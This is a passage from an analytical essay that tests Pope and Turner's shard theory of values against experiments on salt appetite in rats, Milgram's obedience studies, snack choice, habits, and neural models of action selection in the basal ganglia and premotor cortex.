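where *V*ᵢ is the learned prediction for reward *i* and *m*ᵢ is the present need for it. Suppose a rat has learned that the salt lever predicts one unit of salt. If the weight on salt is −1 normally and +2 during a deficiency, the lever's value changes overnight from −1 to +2, and the rat learns nothing new. The sugar lever keeps its value because it never predicted salt.

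In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes attributes the weighting to hardwired circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learned part of the brain predicts that salt is about to arrive, and the inborn part responds to that prediction according to how much salt the body has. This also avoids much of Turner's problem, because genes can specify where taste signals arrive and so can connect a circuit to whatever learns to predict those signals. Once an animal has learned that a lever predicts salt, the circuit responds to the lever, even though genes contain no information about levers.

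Shard theorists could accept this, since they already suppose that sugar rewards a baby only when the baby is hungry. But in their account hunger matters when the sugar arrives, whereas the rats' need changed how strongly a cue attracted them before they had tasted anything. So they would have to accept that an inborn circuit can give a learned prediction a value that no past reward had given it.

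The experiment also meets part of one test for separate subsystems, because a drug changed one motive and left another intact in the same chamber. But it doesn't settle whether the subsystems are separate, because a model by Millidge and colleagues reproduces the result while adding all its predictions into a single value.

### How far the result reaches

Other findings support this result. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes earlier studies in which rats that had tasted something bitter or sour mixed with salt later sought out the bitter or sour taste by itself when they were short of salt. The brain's teaching signal, carried by dopamine neurons, also depends on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the activity of rats' dopamine neurons normally falls below baseline when they taste salt. After the rats lost sodium,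 the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did.

But rats don't always foresee what they will need. Byrnes contrasts the salt result with an experiment that the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine described in 2002. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were tested thirsty, with neither device delivering anything, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

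Byrnes explains the difference mainly by timing. The salt arrived as soon as its lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. A bodily prediction such as "salt is coming" may fade over those few seconds, leaving the rat to rely on what has worked before. In a related study, rats kept pressing a lever for food when they were full but seldom opened the flap to get it. This division would fit a modified shard theory in which inborn needs act directly on what is about to happen, while the value of the earlier steps in a plan comes from experience, as in the story of the baby and the juice.

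Byrnes also mentions that the rats may at times have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food, and could have generalised from that. He thinks this explanation less likely than an inborn circuit, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

### A few inborn systems with learned triggers

Salt is a special case, because a shortage can kill an animal before it learns what it needs. Other needs change motivation too. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) notes that food is more rewarding to a hungry animal and warmth to a cold one, and that hunger also makes cues for food more attractive. How many such systems people inherit is an open question.

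The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp listed seven emotional systems that he thought all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Much of his evidence came from the lower parts of the brain. Electrical stimulation of certain sites there makes an animal attack, flee or explore, and depending on the site, the animal will work to turn the current on or off. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play with each other. Other neuroscientists, such as Joseph LeDoux, object that a circuit for defensive behaviour need not produce a feeling of fear. This objection matters less for the origin of motives, since a rat can inherit a tendency to flee regardless of what it feels.

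Byrnes's account of disgust shows how an inborn reaction could acquire learned triggers. Each time a foul taste sets off the reaction, the part of the brain that learns gets a correction and becomes better at predicting the reaction, until eventually a thought alone can trigger it. Most people feel some disgust at the idea of licking their own armpit, though few have tried it and no gene encodes that idea. What people find disgusting can therefore vary between cultures while the reaction stays much the same.

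On this view, motives still compete. For example, a salt-starved rat might see a lever whose appearance has been followed by both salt and an electric shock. Its hunger for salt would draw it toward the lever, while fear would hold it back. The rat must learn what the lever predicts, but it doesn't need rewards to acquire the hunger or the fear. Ezequiel Morsella's theory of inner conflict likewise involves large response systems, each with its own concern, such as avoiding injury.

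The two accounts differ on how many competing subsystems people have and how much these vary from person to person. If the subsystems grow out of clusters of past reward, there could be hundreds, and two people with different histories could have few in common. If Panksepp is right, there are only a handful of basic ones, and people who grew up in very different places should have the same kinds of conflict over different things.

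## Whether situations switch values on and off

If values grow out of past rewards, each value should be strongest in situations like those where the person was rewarded. Pope and Turner use this idea to explain why people help a child in front of them but not one far away, and why they give little more when more lives are at stake. They also explain why people obeyed orders to hurt someone in Stanley Milgram's experiments, and why hungry people choose different food for next week than people who have just eaten. Psychologists knew all this long before 2022, so shard theory did not predict it, and Pope and Turner call their explanations retrodictions. Explaining a known result is useful mainly when the explanation is better than existing ones.

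### Strangers near and far

The philosopher Peter Singer imagined someone who can save a drowning child by ruining an expensive pair of shoes. Most people would surely do it, yet few donate as much to save a child abroad. Pope and Turner suppose that an inborn circuit rewards people when they see a smile, so most of their rewards for helping children came when they were face to face with the child. Seeing a child in trouble resembles those occasions much more than reading about one does.

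The two cases differ in other ways. Someone beside the pond may be the only person who can help and can be fairly sure that helping will work. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann separated distance from such differences in five experiments published in 2013, and found that distance alone did not change how strongly people felt that someone ought to help. This is consistent with shard theory, in which seeing the child matters more than distance. But the evidence that a vivid victim attracts more help is mixed. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave about twice as much to a named girl in a photograph as to a cause described with statistics. A 2023 replication with about 1,000 participants found no such effect.

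Insensitivity to numbers is harder for the theory to explain. In a 1993 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Pope and Turner suggest that willingness to pay to protect children rises perhaps with the logarithm of their number, because concern for others formed in meetings with one person at a time. Even a logarithm rises too fast to fit the bird survey. The base-10 logarithm is 3.3 for 2,000 birds and 5.3 for 200,000, so people who would pay $80 for the smaller number should pay about $128 for the larger, rather than $88.

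Presumably few of those people had often been rewarded face to face for rescuing birds, either. Daniel Kahneman's explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and a larger number doesn't change the picture. The same explanation applies equally to children. Some economists reply that in most well-run surveys people do offer more to save more, so the size of the effect is disputed.

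### Obedience in Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 Milgram recruited volunteers as "teachers" and had an experimenter tell them to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each mistake. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. As Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) point out, only some versions of the experiment led a clear majority to give every shock. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, collected the results of all 23 versions, including these:

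| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: learner shouts from the next room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the teacher to continue alone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 | 10% |
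| Teacher chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Pope and Turner argue that parents and teachers have rewarded people for obeying, so obedience is a strong value when an authority figure is present and the procedure looks official. They say they could not have predicted how many people would obey. Obedience fell when the experimenter left or the learner came closer, which fits their explanation. Each version had 40 people, so the difference between sharing a room with the learner and holding the learner's hand could easily be chance. But when Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions with 740 participants, the experimenter's distance and the learner's closeness were among eight features reliably associated with obedience.

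The setting was not one of the eight, although Milgram had moved one version from Yale to a dingy office in an industrial town. Later replications are consistent with this. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70 per cent of participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's study. Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues found obedience close to Milgram's level in a 2025 replication, and neither the location nor the framing of the study made a significant difference. So the presence of an authority matters, but official surroundings seem to matter much less than Pope and Turner's explanation implies.

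Dariusz Doliński, who worked on another recent analysis of the versions of Milgram's experiment, told Medical Xpress (2024) that participants had to choose between harming the learner and harming the experimenter. Being physically close to someone increases empathy with them, which explains the effect of distance without appealing to past rewards for obedience. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, in *'Happy to have been of service'*, favour "engaged followership", the view that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims.

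Recordings of the sessions fit poorly with that view. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of 136 sessions by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. Participants were supposed to follow a five-step procedure for every shock, from reading out a question to announcing the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants followed it throughout. On average, they broke it in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who eventually refused to continue. Obedient participants most often broke it by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which made the memory test pointless. People devoted to the science should have followed its rules more carefully. The official procedure doesn't look like much of a trigger either, if people kept giving shocks after they stopped following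 it, though the tapes can't show whether they broke the rules out of stress or for some other reason.

Milgram varied the situation but not the participants' histories, so his results don't show that past rewards explain the situation's effect on obedience. A test of shard theory would compare people whose parents and teachers had rewarded obedience to different degrees.

### Choosing next week's snack

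Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam a free snack and asked them to choose it a week ahead. The choices were apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and each person knew at which of those times the snack would arrive. With 50 people in each group, the percentages choosing an unhealthy snack were:

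| | Snack due in the late afternoon | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose in the late afternoon | 78% | 44% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

On average, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to pick junk food if they chose while hungry, and about 32 points more likely if they expected to be hungry. Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, so tiredness may have contributed. Most people who had picked fruit changed their minds when the snacks arrived, which involves impatience as well as hunger.

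Unlike shard theory, a rival account did predict the effect of present hunger. Loewenstein had argued in 1996 that people in one bodily state find it hard to imagine what they will want in another, and Read and van Leeuwen designed their study to test this "empathy gap". In 2003 Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin expressed the idea as a formula. If *U*(*x*, *s*) is how much a person enjoys snack *x* in state *s*, the person values a future snack at

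(1 − *α*)*U*(*x*, later state) + *αU*(*x*, present state)

where *α* is the weight that the present state wrongly receives. If the share of people choosing junk food rises in proportion to this value, the Amsterdam figures imply an *α* of 20/(20 + 32), or about 0.38.

Pope and Turner deny that people make this mistake. They say adults know they will later crave the chocolate bar, but the values that favour fruit are more active in someone who has just eaten. The two explanations differ over what people would predict when they have no choice to make. In a 2003 study by Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein, people who had just exercised were more likely than people about to exercise to say that lost hikers would suffer more from thirst than from hunger. They were making a prediction about strangers, not choosing a drink, so their own thirst had affected their beliefs. The empathy gap explains this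 easily, but shard theory does not, because it separates the world model, which makes predictions, from values, which are shaped by reward.

Hunger, too, may affect more than how much people value food. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found that people became less willing to wait for both food and non-food rewards when they were hungry. By contrast, a lack of salt changed the rats' response to one lever but had no significant effect on their response to the other.

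### Popcorn and old habits

Research on habits offers better support. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave free popcorn to 98 people who were about to watch trailers in a campus cinema. Some of the popcorn was an hour old, and some was a week old and stale. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room. Everyone later rated their popcorn and reported how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

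People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films disliked the stale popcorn as much as anyone else, but in the cinema they ate about 63 per cent of the box whether it was stale or fresh. People who rarely ate popcorn at films ate 30 percentage points less when it was stale. In the meeting room, even the habitual eaters ate 23 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. In a second experiment, 89 people ate in the cinema from boxes with a handle that kept one hand busy. Habitual eaters ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh with their usual hand. With the other hand they ate 13 points less of the stale popcorn, a difference just short of statistical significance.

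A simple shard should behave like this, running in its usual setting whatever the person thinks of the food. But habit researchers had already reached the same conclusion. *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) describes habits as associations with stable features of time and place, stored in memory separately from intentions. Its study of students who changed universities found that old habits survived mainly where the new setting resembled the old one. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) defends this view against psychologists who think habits still depend on goals.

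The popcorn result is also less secure than it sounds. The key statistical tests gave *p*-values of 0.043 and 0.029, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. These rose to 0.07 and 0.13 once the researchers allowed for how much each person liked the popcorn. In the cinema, habitual eaters ate about 10 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true difference could be as large as the one in the meeting room. Neal and colleagues recruited the cinema group from filmgoers and the meeting-room group with flyers, so the groups may have differed in more than their surroundings.

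Far more experiments have found renewal, the return of an old response in its old setting. Mark Bouton has studied it since the 1970s. Suppose a rat learns in one chamber that a tone comes before a shock. In a second chamber, with a different floor and smell, the tone sounds without any shock until the rat stops freezing, a procedure called extinction. When the rat returns to the first chamber, the tone frightens it again. Rats that have stopped pressing a lever for food also start again when they return to the chamber where pressing used to produce food. In a 2005 experiment on people, Debora Vansteenwegen and colleagues changed the lighting of a room, and fear responses returned when they restored the original lighting. The effect is less consistent in people treated for phobias.

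Renewal shows that unlearning a response doesn't erase it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule produces renewal without separate subsystems. After many trials, the baby in the earlier example gives the kitchen and the sight of the pouch a strength of 0.5 each. If the baby then finds only empty pouches in the garden, the pouch and the garden lose strength together until their total is zero, which leaves the pouch at 0.25 and the garden at −0.25. When the baby returns to the kitchen, the pull of the juice is 0.25 + 0.5, or 0.75. Bouton's experiments suggest that, besides adding or subtracting strength, real settings help determine which of two memories about a cue an animal uses.

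Bouton also found an asymmetry that Pope and Turner don't mention. A rat that has learned to fear a tone usually fears it almost as much in a new chamber, while its later learning that the tone is safe depends most on the setting. Lever-pressing for food does weaken somewhat in a new place. It is therefore only partly true that a response is strongest where reward or punishment trained it.

### Stable people in changing situations

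Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires ask people how important it is to them to be rich, for example, or to help those around them. Most people report roughly the same priorities when asked again several years later, which would not happen if situations completely controlled values. Personality is stable too. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies in 2000 and found that scores about seven years apart correlated at 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70.

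People usually answer such questionnaires while sitting quietly and thinking about themselves in general. A value that became strong only when someone saw a child drowning would not affect the answers. People's behavior is much less consistent from one situation to the next. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty in one test correlated with honesty in another at only about 0.23. Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that such correlations rarely exceed 0.3.

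Both findings can be true because averages cancel out the effects of particular situations. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at *r*, the averages of two separate sets of *k* situations should correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.23 and 25 situations in each set, the correlation between the two sets' averages is 0.88. A child's honesty in one test predicts little about their honesty in the next, but their average over 25 tests predicts their average over the next 25 quite well. William Fleeson found the same pattern in adults who reported their behaviour several times a day. A person was outgoing at some moments and withdrawn at others, but their average hardly changed from week to week.

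So stable averages are compatible with values that depend on context. But they count against the idea that each situation activates a value with its own unrelated history, because honesty in one test would then not correlate at all with honesty in another. Shard theorists could explain the correlation by inherited differences or by rewards that influence behaviour in many settings.

A study at a summer camp provided evidence closer to their claim. In 1994 Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published observations of 53 children, whom staff had watched for an average of 167 hours each in five kinds of situation. One child might be unusually aggressive when a peer teased them but not when an adult warned them, while another might show the reverse. These patterns were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.47 for verbal aggression between separate sets of observations. The children differed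 consistently in which situations made them aggressive, as well as in how aggressive they were overall, but the study didn't trace these differences to past rewards.

### Sunflowers and pigeons

The invented claim that sunflowers make people timid is a weak test of whether shard theory rules anything out, because Pope and Turner already knew it was false. If they had believed it, they might have searched harder for rewards that could have produced the effect. The reader who connected sunflowers with calm places easily found such rewards.

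A fairer way to test shard theory is to apply it to a claim that psychologists once believed. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. A shard theorist could easily have explained this, because most people have been rewarded for slowing down beside elderly relatives. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed people with infrared sensors and found no effect, except when the experimenters expected one. If shard theory can explain an effect that probably isn't real, it gains little support from explaining real effects. Shard theorists could test it better by first writing down the relevant rewards, then using them to pick out the real effects from a list of real and invented ones.

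Pope and Turner try to explain the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with a poor plan because they have already invested in it. Part of their explanation is that the values active at the moment are probably the ones that chose the plan. They admit that one condition of a pigeon experiment seems to contradict their account. They respond that no theory is likely to fit every finding on bias, and that they may have applied their own wrongly. That is candid, but if a bad fit can always be blamed on the application, no single experiment can count against the theory.

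Other pigeon experiments suggest that a better account would need to include whether the animal can tell when to give up. In 2005 Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino trained pigeons to peck a key for food. Food came after 10 pecks half the time and after 40, 80 or 160 the rest of the time, and the bird could peck a second key to start afresh. After 10 pecks without food, continuing took an average of 70 more, whereas a bird that always gave up at that point needed only about 20 to get food, not counting pecks on the second key. When the key changed colour after the tenth peck, all the pigeons gave up at the right time. Without the colour change, three of the four kept pecking. They may have lost track of how many pecks they had made, which would explain their persistence without assuming that they valued the original plan.

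The birds' history of rewards matters too. In *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2016), pigeons with no relevant experience did not prefer the option that needed more work. Some, but not all, came to prefer it after particular histories of reward. Pope and Turner expect this kind of dependence on past rewards.

### What a single utility function can also explain

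A utility function with context as an input can fit any choices after the fact, so it should count as an explanation only if it is simple and someone could have written it down beforehand. Most of these findings can be explained by a function that meets that standard. Greater concern for people the decision-maker can see would explain the drowning child, and concern that levels off as numbers grow would explain the birds. In Milgram's experiments, a participant could have weighed the learner's pain against the experimenter's displeasure, giving more weight to whoever was closer. Loewenstein and colleagues had already written down a suitable function for the snacks. Explaining renewal requires only a term for the combination of cue and setting. The children at the camp could each have had a stable function that gave different weights to teasing and to warnings.

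The popcorn experiments are harder to explain this way. If popcorn is more enjoyable in a cinema, people should eat more of it there, but they should still prefer it fresh. Using the wrong hand makes eating harder, but that shouldn't make habitual eaters care more about staleness. A theorist could add a term for which hand a person uses, but nobody would have thought of it before seeing the results. A habit that is separate from the person's judgement of the food explains the results better. But this finding has some of the weakest statistics, and it concerns a habit of eating popcorn that people said they didn't like.

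## How the brain selects one action from several

Shard theorists say that active shards "bid" for plans, meaning that they influence the planner instead of voting on movements directly. Past reward has shaped how they do so. In the story of the baby, the juice shard fires in whatever way made juice-getting plans more likely in the past. It may bring a memory of juice to mind at a good moment, or count against plans that don't involve juice. If thinking of a pouch has never led to juice, the shard has no special tendency to prompt that thought. Chan pointed out that shard theorists specify little beyond this, leaving open what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, how the planner works and how the bids combine into one action.

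### From strengths to a choice

A simple way to fill the gap is to add up the bids for each plan and apply the softmax rule, which researchers in reinforcement learning often use to turn strengths into probabilities. If the bids for plan *i* add up to *s*ᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where the sum covers every plan under consideration. Suppose the bids add up to 2 for reaching for the juice, 1 for turning to a friendly adult and 0 for staying put. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. The baby therefore chooses the juice about 67 per cent of the time, the adult 24 per cent and staying put 9 per cent.

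The strongest plan usually wins, but a weaker one sometimes does, as when someone who nearly always orders coffee orders tea. How often a weaker plan wins depends on the scale of the strengths. If every strength were tripled, the baby would choose the juice 95 per cent of the time. To predict choices, a shard theorist would need to measure the strengths independently of those choices.

The rule also implies that the baby should prefer the juice to the adult by 2.7 to 1, whatever other plans are available. Adults don't always behave this way. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto offered people two products and found that adding a third, clearly worse than the first but not the second, made people more likely to choose the first. The effect is weaker when people see the products than when they read numerical descriptions. Shard theorists could reply that the third product changes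 the context and therefore the bids, but if any new option can change the bids, the rule predicts very little.

The rule doesn't prevent dithering either. If the baby reapplied it every second with these strengths, it would change plans about half the time, so the brain needs some way of holding on to a choice. The rule also works equally well if a single valuation system supplies all three strengths, so evidence that separate processes compete has to come from studying the brain.

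### Releasing one action and holding back the rest

In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that vertebrates have a central selector in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. Part of their argument was that a central selector needs fewer connections. If each of *n* competing systems could suppress every other one directly, the brain would need *n*(*n* − 1) connections, or 90 for ten systems. A central selector needs one connection from each system and one back to it, or 20 for ten systems.

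Sten Grillner's group at the Karolinska Institute has worked out much of the circuit in the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 500 million years ago. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic circuit as virtually identical in lampreys and mammals. At rest, the output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the motor centres of the midbrain and brainstem, so every action is off by default.

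A signal for a movement reaches the striatum from the cortex, or the equivalent region in lampreys. Most striatal neurons are silent at rest and hard to excite, so the signal may have no effect unless others arrive at the same time, such as a burst of dopamine. If the striatal neurons fire, they inhibit the output neurons that were holding back one motor centre. That centre can then produce its movement while the others stay inhibited. In mice, using light to activate the striatal neurons for the tongue is enough to cause licking. *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons* describes similar inhibition of eye movements in monkeys, whose eyes can move when the output neurons slow their firing.

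A reader of Pope and Turner's essay noticed how closely this resembles bidding. In Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*, which uses the same word, regions of the lamprey's brain bid to flee, mate or build a nest, and the striatum selects the strongest bid. This gives shard theorists a plausible mechanism for competition, but it doesn't support their claim about learning, because a lamprey's tendencies to flee and mate probably depend little on its own past rewards. According to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, the lamprey's basal ganglia contain modules for basic functions such as locomotion, posture and eye movements, and evolution later added more.

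Reward could still adjust how strongly each action competes for selection. Dopamine can strengthen the connections between the cortex and the striatal neurons that just helped produce a movement. The next time the cortex sends the same signal, it should produce that movement more easily.

### Where newer recordings complicate the picture

The striatum may not be able to compare all the requests it receives. Its neurons inhibit their neighbours, which could let one group suppress another, but this inhibition extends only about 0.15 millimetres. Frost-Nylén and colleagues calculate that in a mouse it could affect competition within the area for one limb, but not between areas for different parts of the body. That suits movements that can happen together, such as walking and chewing, but doesn't explain how the striatum would select between fleeing and feeding, which both involve the whole body.

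D2 neurons, one of the two main types of neuron in the striatum, do more than suppress movement, which is their role in the standard account, where D1 neurons promote it. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, Rodrigues-Vaz, Athalye and colleagues (2025) trained mice to push or pull a joystick that didn't move. The team could tell equally well from either type's activity whether a mouse was pushing or pulling. They then used light to stimulate groups of 4 to 11 neurons associated with one of the actions. Stimulating a "pull" group made a mouse pull harder if it was already pulling but did not make it push harder, and the reverse was true of "push" groups. This happened with both D1 and D2 neurons.

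When the researchers in the same study rewarded only one action, normal mice performed it more often. Mutant mice, whose striatal connections could not strengthen normally, kept to their original preference. Yet their striatal activity distinguished pushing from pulling just as well as that of normal mice. Reward therefore seems to change how often a mouse selects an action, as Pope and Turner would expect, but the striatum can represent the action without that learning.

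Timing raises a more basic doubt about whether the basal ganglia are the central selector. *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* reports that when monkeys chose a target according to a symbol, signals for the chosen action appeared in the globus pallidus, which includes an output region of the basal ganglia, about 30 milliseconds later than in the cortex. If the cortex has already selected an action by then, the basal ganglia may release or invigorate it rather than choose it. The order could differ for habits or emergencies, when an animal doesn't have to interpret a symbol.

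### Building up to a commitment

The softmax rule gives the probability of each choice but not how long the choice takes. Evidence accumulation models predict both. In the simplest version, a running tally starts halfway between two thresholds, one for each option. Evidence moves the tally towards the better option's threshold on average, while random noise pushes it back and forth. The brain commits to an option when the tally reaches that option's threshold.

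Let *v* be the average movement of the tally per unit of time, and let *a* be the distance from the starting point to either threshold. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the chance of choosing the better option and the average time taken are

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

*T* = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*)

With *v* at 0.5 and *a* at 1, the better option wins 73 per cent of the time, and the average decision takes 0.92 units of time. The softmax rule would choose juice over the adult exactly as often if those were the only two plans. A noisy build-up can therefore produce the rule's probabilities without a separate random draw in the brain. Doubling the distance to the thresholds raises the better option's share to 88 per cent, but the average decision takes 3.05 units, more than three times as long. Likewise, people told to be careful tend to answer more slowly and make fewer mistakes.

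This model uses only one tally to choose between two options. Musacchio (2025), in *Shared dynamics, diverse responses*, discusses a similar finding by Genkin and colleagues. In the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, neurons with very different firing patterns all reflected one shared decision variable. Such a variable could be a single process favouring left or right, or summarise two processes that inhibit each other so strongly that one falls whenever the other rises. A good fit to an accumulation model therefore doesn't show how many processes are competing.

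Some decisions must also be made before the evidence is clear. Thura, Cabana and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, studied this with a game in which 15 tokens jumped one at a time from a central circle to one of two targets. Two monkeys had to reach for the target that would end up with more tokens. They could wait for more jumps, or guess early and save time because the remaining tokens then moved faster. In the model that best explains such choices, the brain multiplies the current evidence by an urgency signal that grows over time, and commits when the product reaches a threshold.

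Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and evidence is the probability of being right minus 0.5. When urgency is 1, a monkey will reach only if it is at least 90 per cent sure. When urgency rises to 2, 70 per cent is enough.

The researchers recorded 736 neurons in five brain areas. Until the monkeys committed to a choice, one pattern of activity across these neurons followed the evidence closely, with a correlation of 0.92. Afterwards, it reflected only the choice. The prefrontal area mainly reflected evidence, the globus pallidus mainly reflected urgency, and the premotor and motor areas reflected both. The neurons did not fall into separate groups for deciding and for moving.

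This evidence suggests that the basal ganglia contribute more to ending a decision than to choosing the action. *Turning decisions into actions*, a commentary on the study, suggests that competition in the cortex is weak at first, so several possible actions can coexist until rising urgency lets one take over. This could also help explain Parkinson's disease, in which people lose dopamine and have trouble starting movements. *Clinical severity in Parkinson's disease is determined by decline in cortical compensation* describes a theory that patients' urgency signal is disrupted, so the cortex must gather more evidence before they can act.

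Urgency doesn't favour any particular option, so it isn't a bid. Its effect resembles multiplying every strength in the softmax rule by the same number, which makes the strongest plan more likely to be chosen. Shard theorists would need to add something like it, because the same bids can produce a quick or slow decision.

### Several movements prepared together

Paul Cisek's 2007 affordance competition hypothesis holds that the brain chooses between actions while it is still preparing them. Psychologists used to assume that the brain first chooses a target and then works out how to reach it. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as picking up a cup within reach. Cisek proposed that the brain starts to prepare several such actions at once, and that they compete within the circuits that will control the winning movement. Evidence, expected reward and effort all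 influence the competition.

Zhong, Pouratian and Christopoulos (2025) built a working model of the hypothesis in *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*. Each group of simulated neurons represents a direction of reach. A group becomes more active if there is a target in its direction and the expected reward is high, and less active if the reach would take a lot of effort. Groups for different targets inhibit each other until one passes a threshold and starts a movement. The model predicts that people will take longer to start moving when they have two targets to choose from, as volunteers did in the experiment.

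Zhong and colleagues also tested what happens when people have to switch targets during a reach. If switching continues the original competition, the brain shouldn't need to stop the old movement first. People were slower to start moving when they knew they might have to stop, but not when they knew they might have to switch, which supports Cisek's view. Once moving, however, they took longer to switch to a target that had been visible from the start than to one that appeared unexpectedly. This is harder to explain, because a reach to the visible target should have been quicker if it had been partly prepared. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an unexpected target triggers a separate pause mechanism. Another possibility is that the competition had suppressed the losing reach, which then took time to recover.

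Cisek and John Kalaska provided the main neural evidence in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005). They showed monkeys two possible targets and only later gave a cue that identified the right one. While the monkeys waited, 43 per cent of the direction-tuned premotor neurons fired when either target lay near their preferred direction. Together, the neurons carried two directional signals at once, and a later change in activity reflected the choice between them.

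Two actions under way at once would be good evidence for competing subsystems, so it matters whether the monkeys really had two plans.

### One plan or two?

Some of the evidence that the brain prepares two reaches at once comes from people who have to start moving before they know which of two targets is correct. They often set off in a direction between the targets, then turn towards the correct one when it is revealed. The starting direction could be an average of the two prepared reaches.

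Aiming between two targets could also be a single sensible plan, since someone who starts down the middle can still turn either way. A middle course helps only if there is time to correct it, so a flexible planner should use it when moving slowly and guess when moving fast. Averaging two plans, however, should produce a middle course at any speed. In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, Aaron Wong and Adrian Haith found that people's tendency to aim between the targets did depend on speed. They argue that it is hard to see how averaging in the premotor cortex could produce this effect.

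Jason Gallivan and colleagues used one target that people could reach with the wrist turned either way and another that allowed only one posture. When either target could be the destination, people who ended up reaching for the first tended to use the posture the second required. They were also quicker to start and finish the reach when the postures matched. *Action plan co-optimization reveals the parallel encoding of competing reach movements* concludes that people had prepared both reaches and adjusted each to fit the other. Another explanation is that they had prepared a single posture that worked for both targets.

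Oostwoud Wijdenes, Ivry and Bays (2016), in *Competition between movement plans increases motor variability*, found that people's movements became less consistent when they had to prepare more than one. This would happen if two plans drew on the same limited resource, but also if people prepared a single plan and sometimes had to replace it at the last moment.

Brain recordings should show whether an animal plans several actions at once, but the early ones were ambiguous. Researchers used single electrodes and recorded few neurons at a time, so they had to average over many trials. If a monkey planned to reach right on half the trials and left on the other half, the neurons for both directions would look moderately active on average, just as if the monkey had planned both reaches every time.

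Cisek and Kalaska had checked for guessing of this kind. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, showed that the check works if monkeys guess evenly but fails if they favour one target. When they simulated animals that planned only one reach at a time, usually to the same side, the check wrongly indicated two plans. Their two real monkeys had strong preferences. In one session, 88 per cent of one monkey's early activity on left-or-right trials indicated a reach to the right.

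Dekleva and colleagues avoided averaging by recording more than 100 neurons at once, which let them estimate a monkey's plan from moment to moment. They first measured the activity that went with planning a reach to each target alone. Then they scored activity from 0 to 1 according to how closely it resembled the plans for both targets at the same time. Scores above 0.2 were rare when there was only one target, so they treated higher scores as possible signs of two plans:

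| Activity scoring above 0.2 | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| One target | 3% | 1% |
| Two targets | 6% | 3% |
| Simulated monkey planning both reaches | 84% | 87% |

With two targets, the monkeys' brain activity therefore looked almost the same as with one. The plan that formed first also predicted which target a monkey would choose when either was allowed. In more than 90 per cent of errors, the monkey stuck with or returned to its first plan even after seeing which target was correct. If people's larger plans work the same way, the first plan that comes to mind could win for reasons other than the strength of the values behind it.

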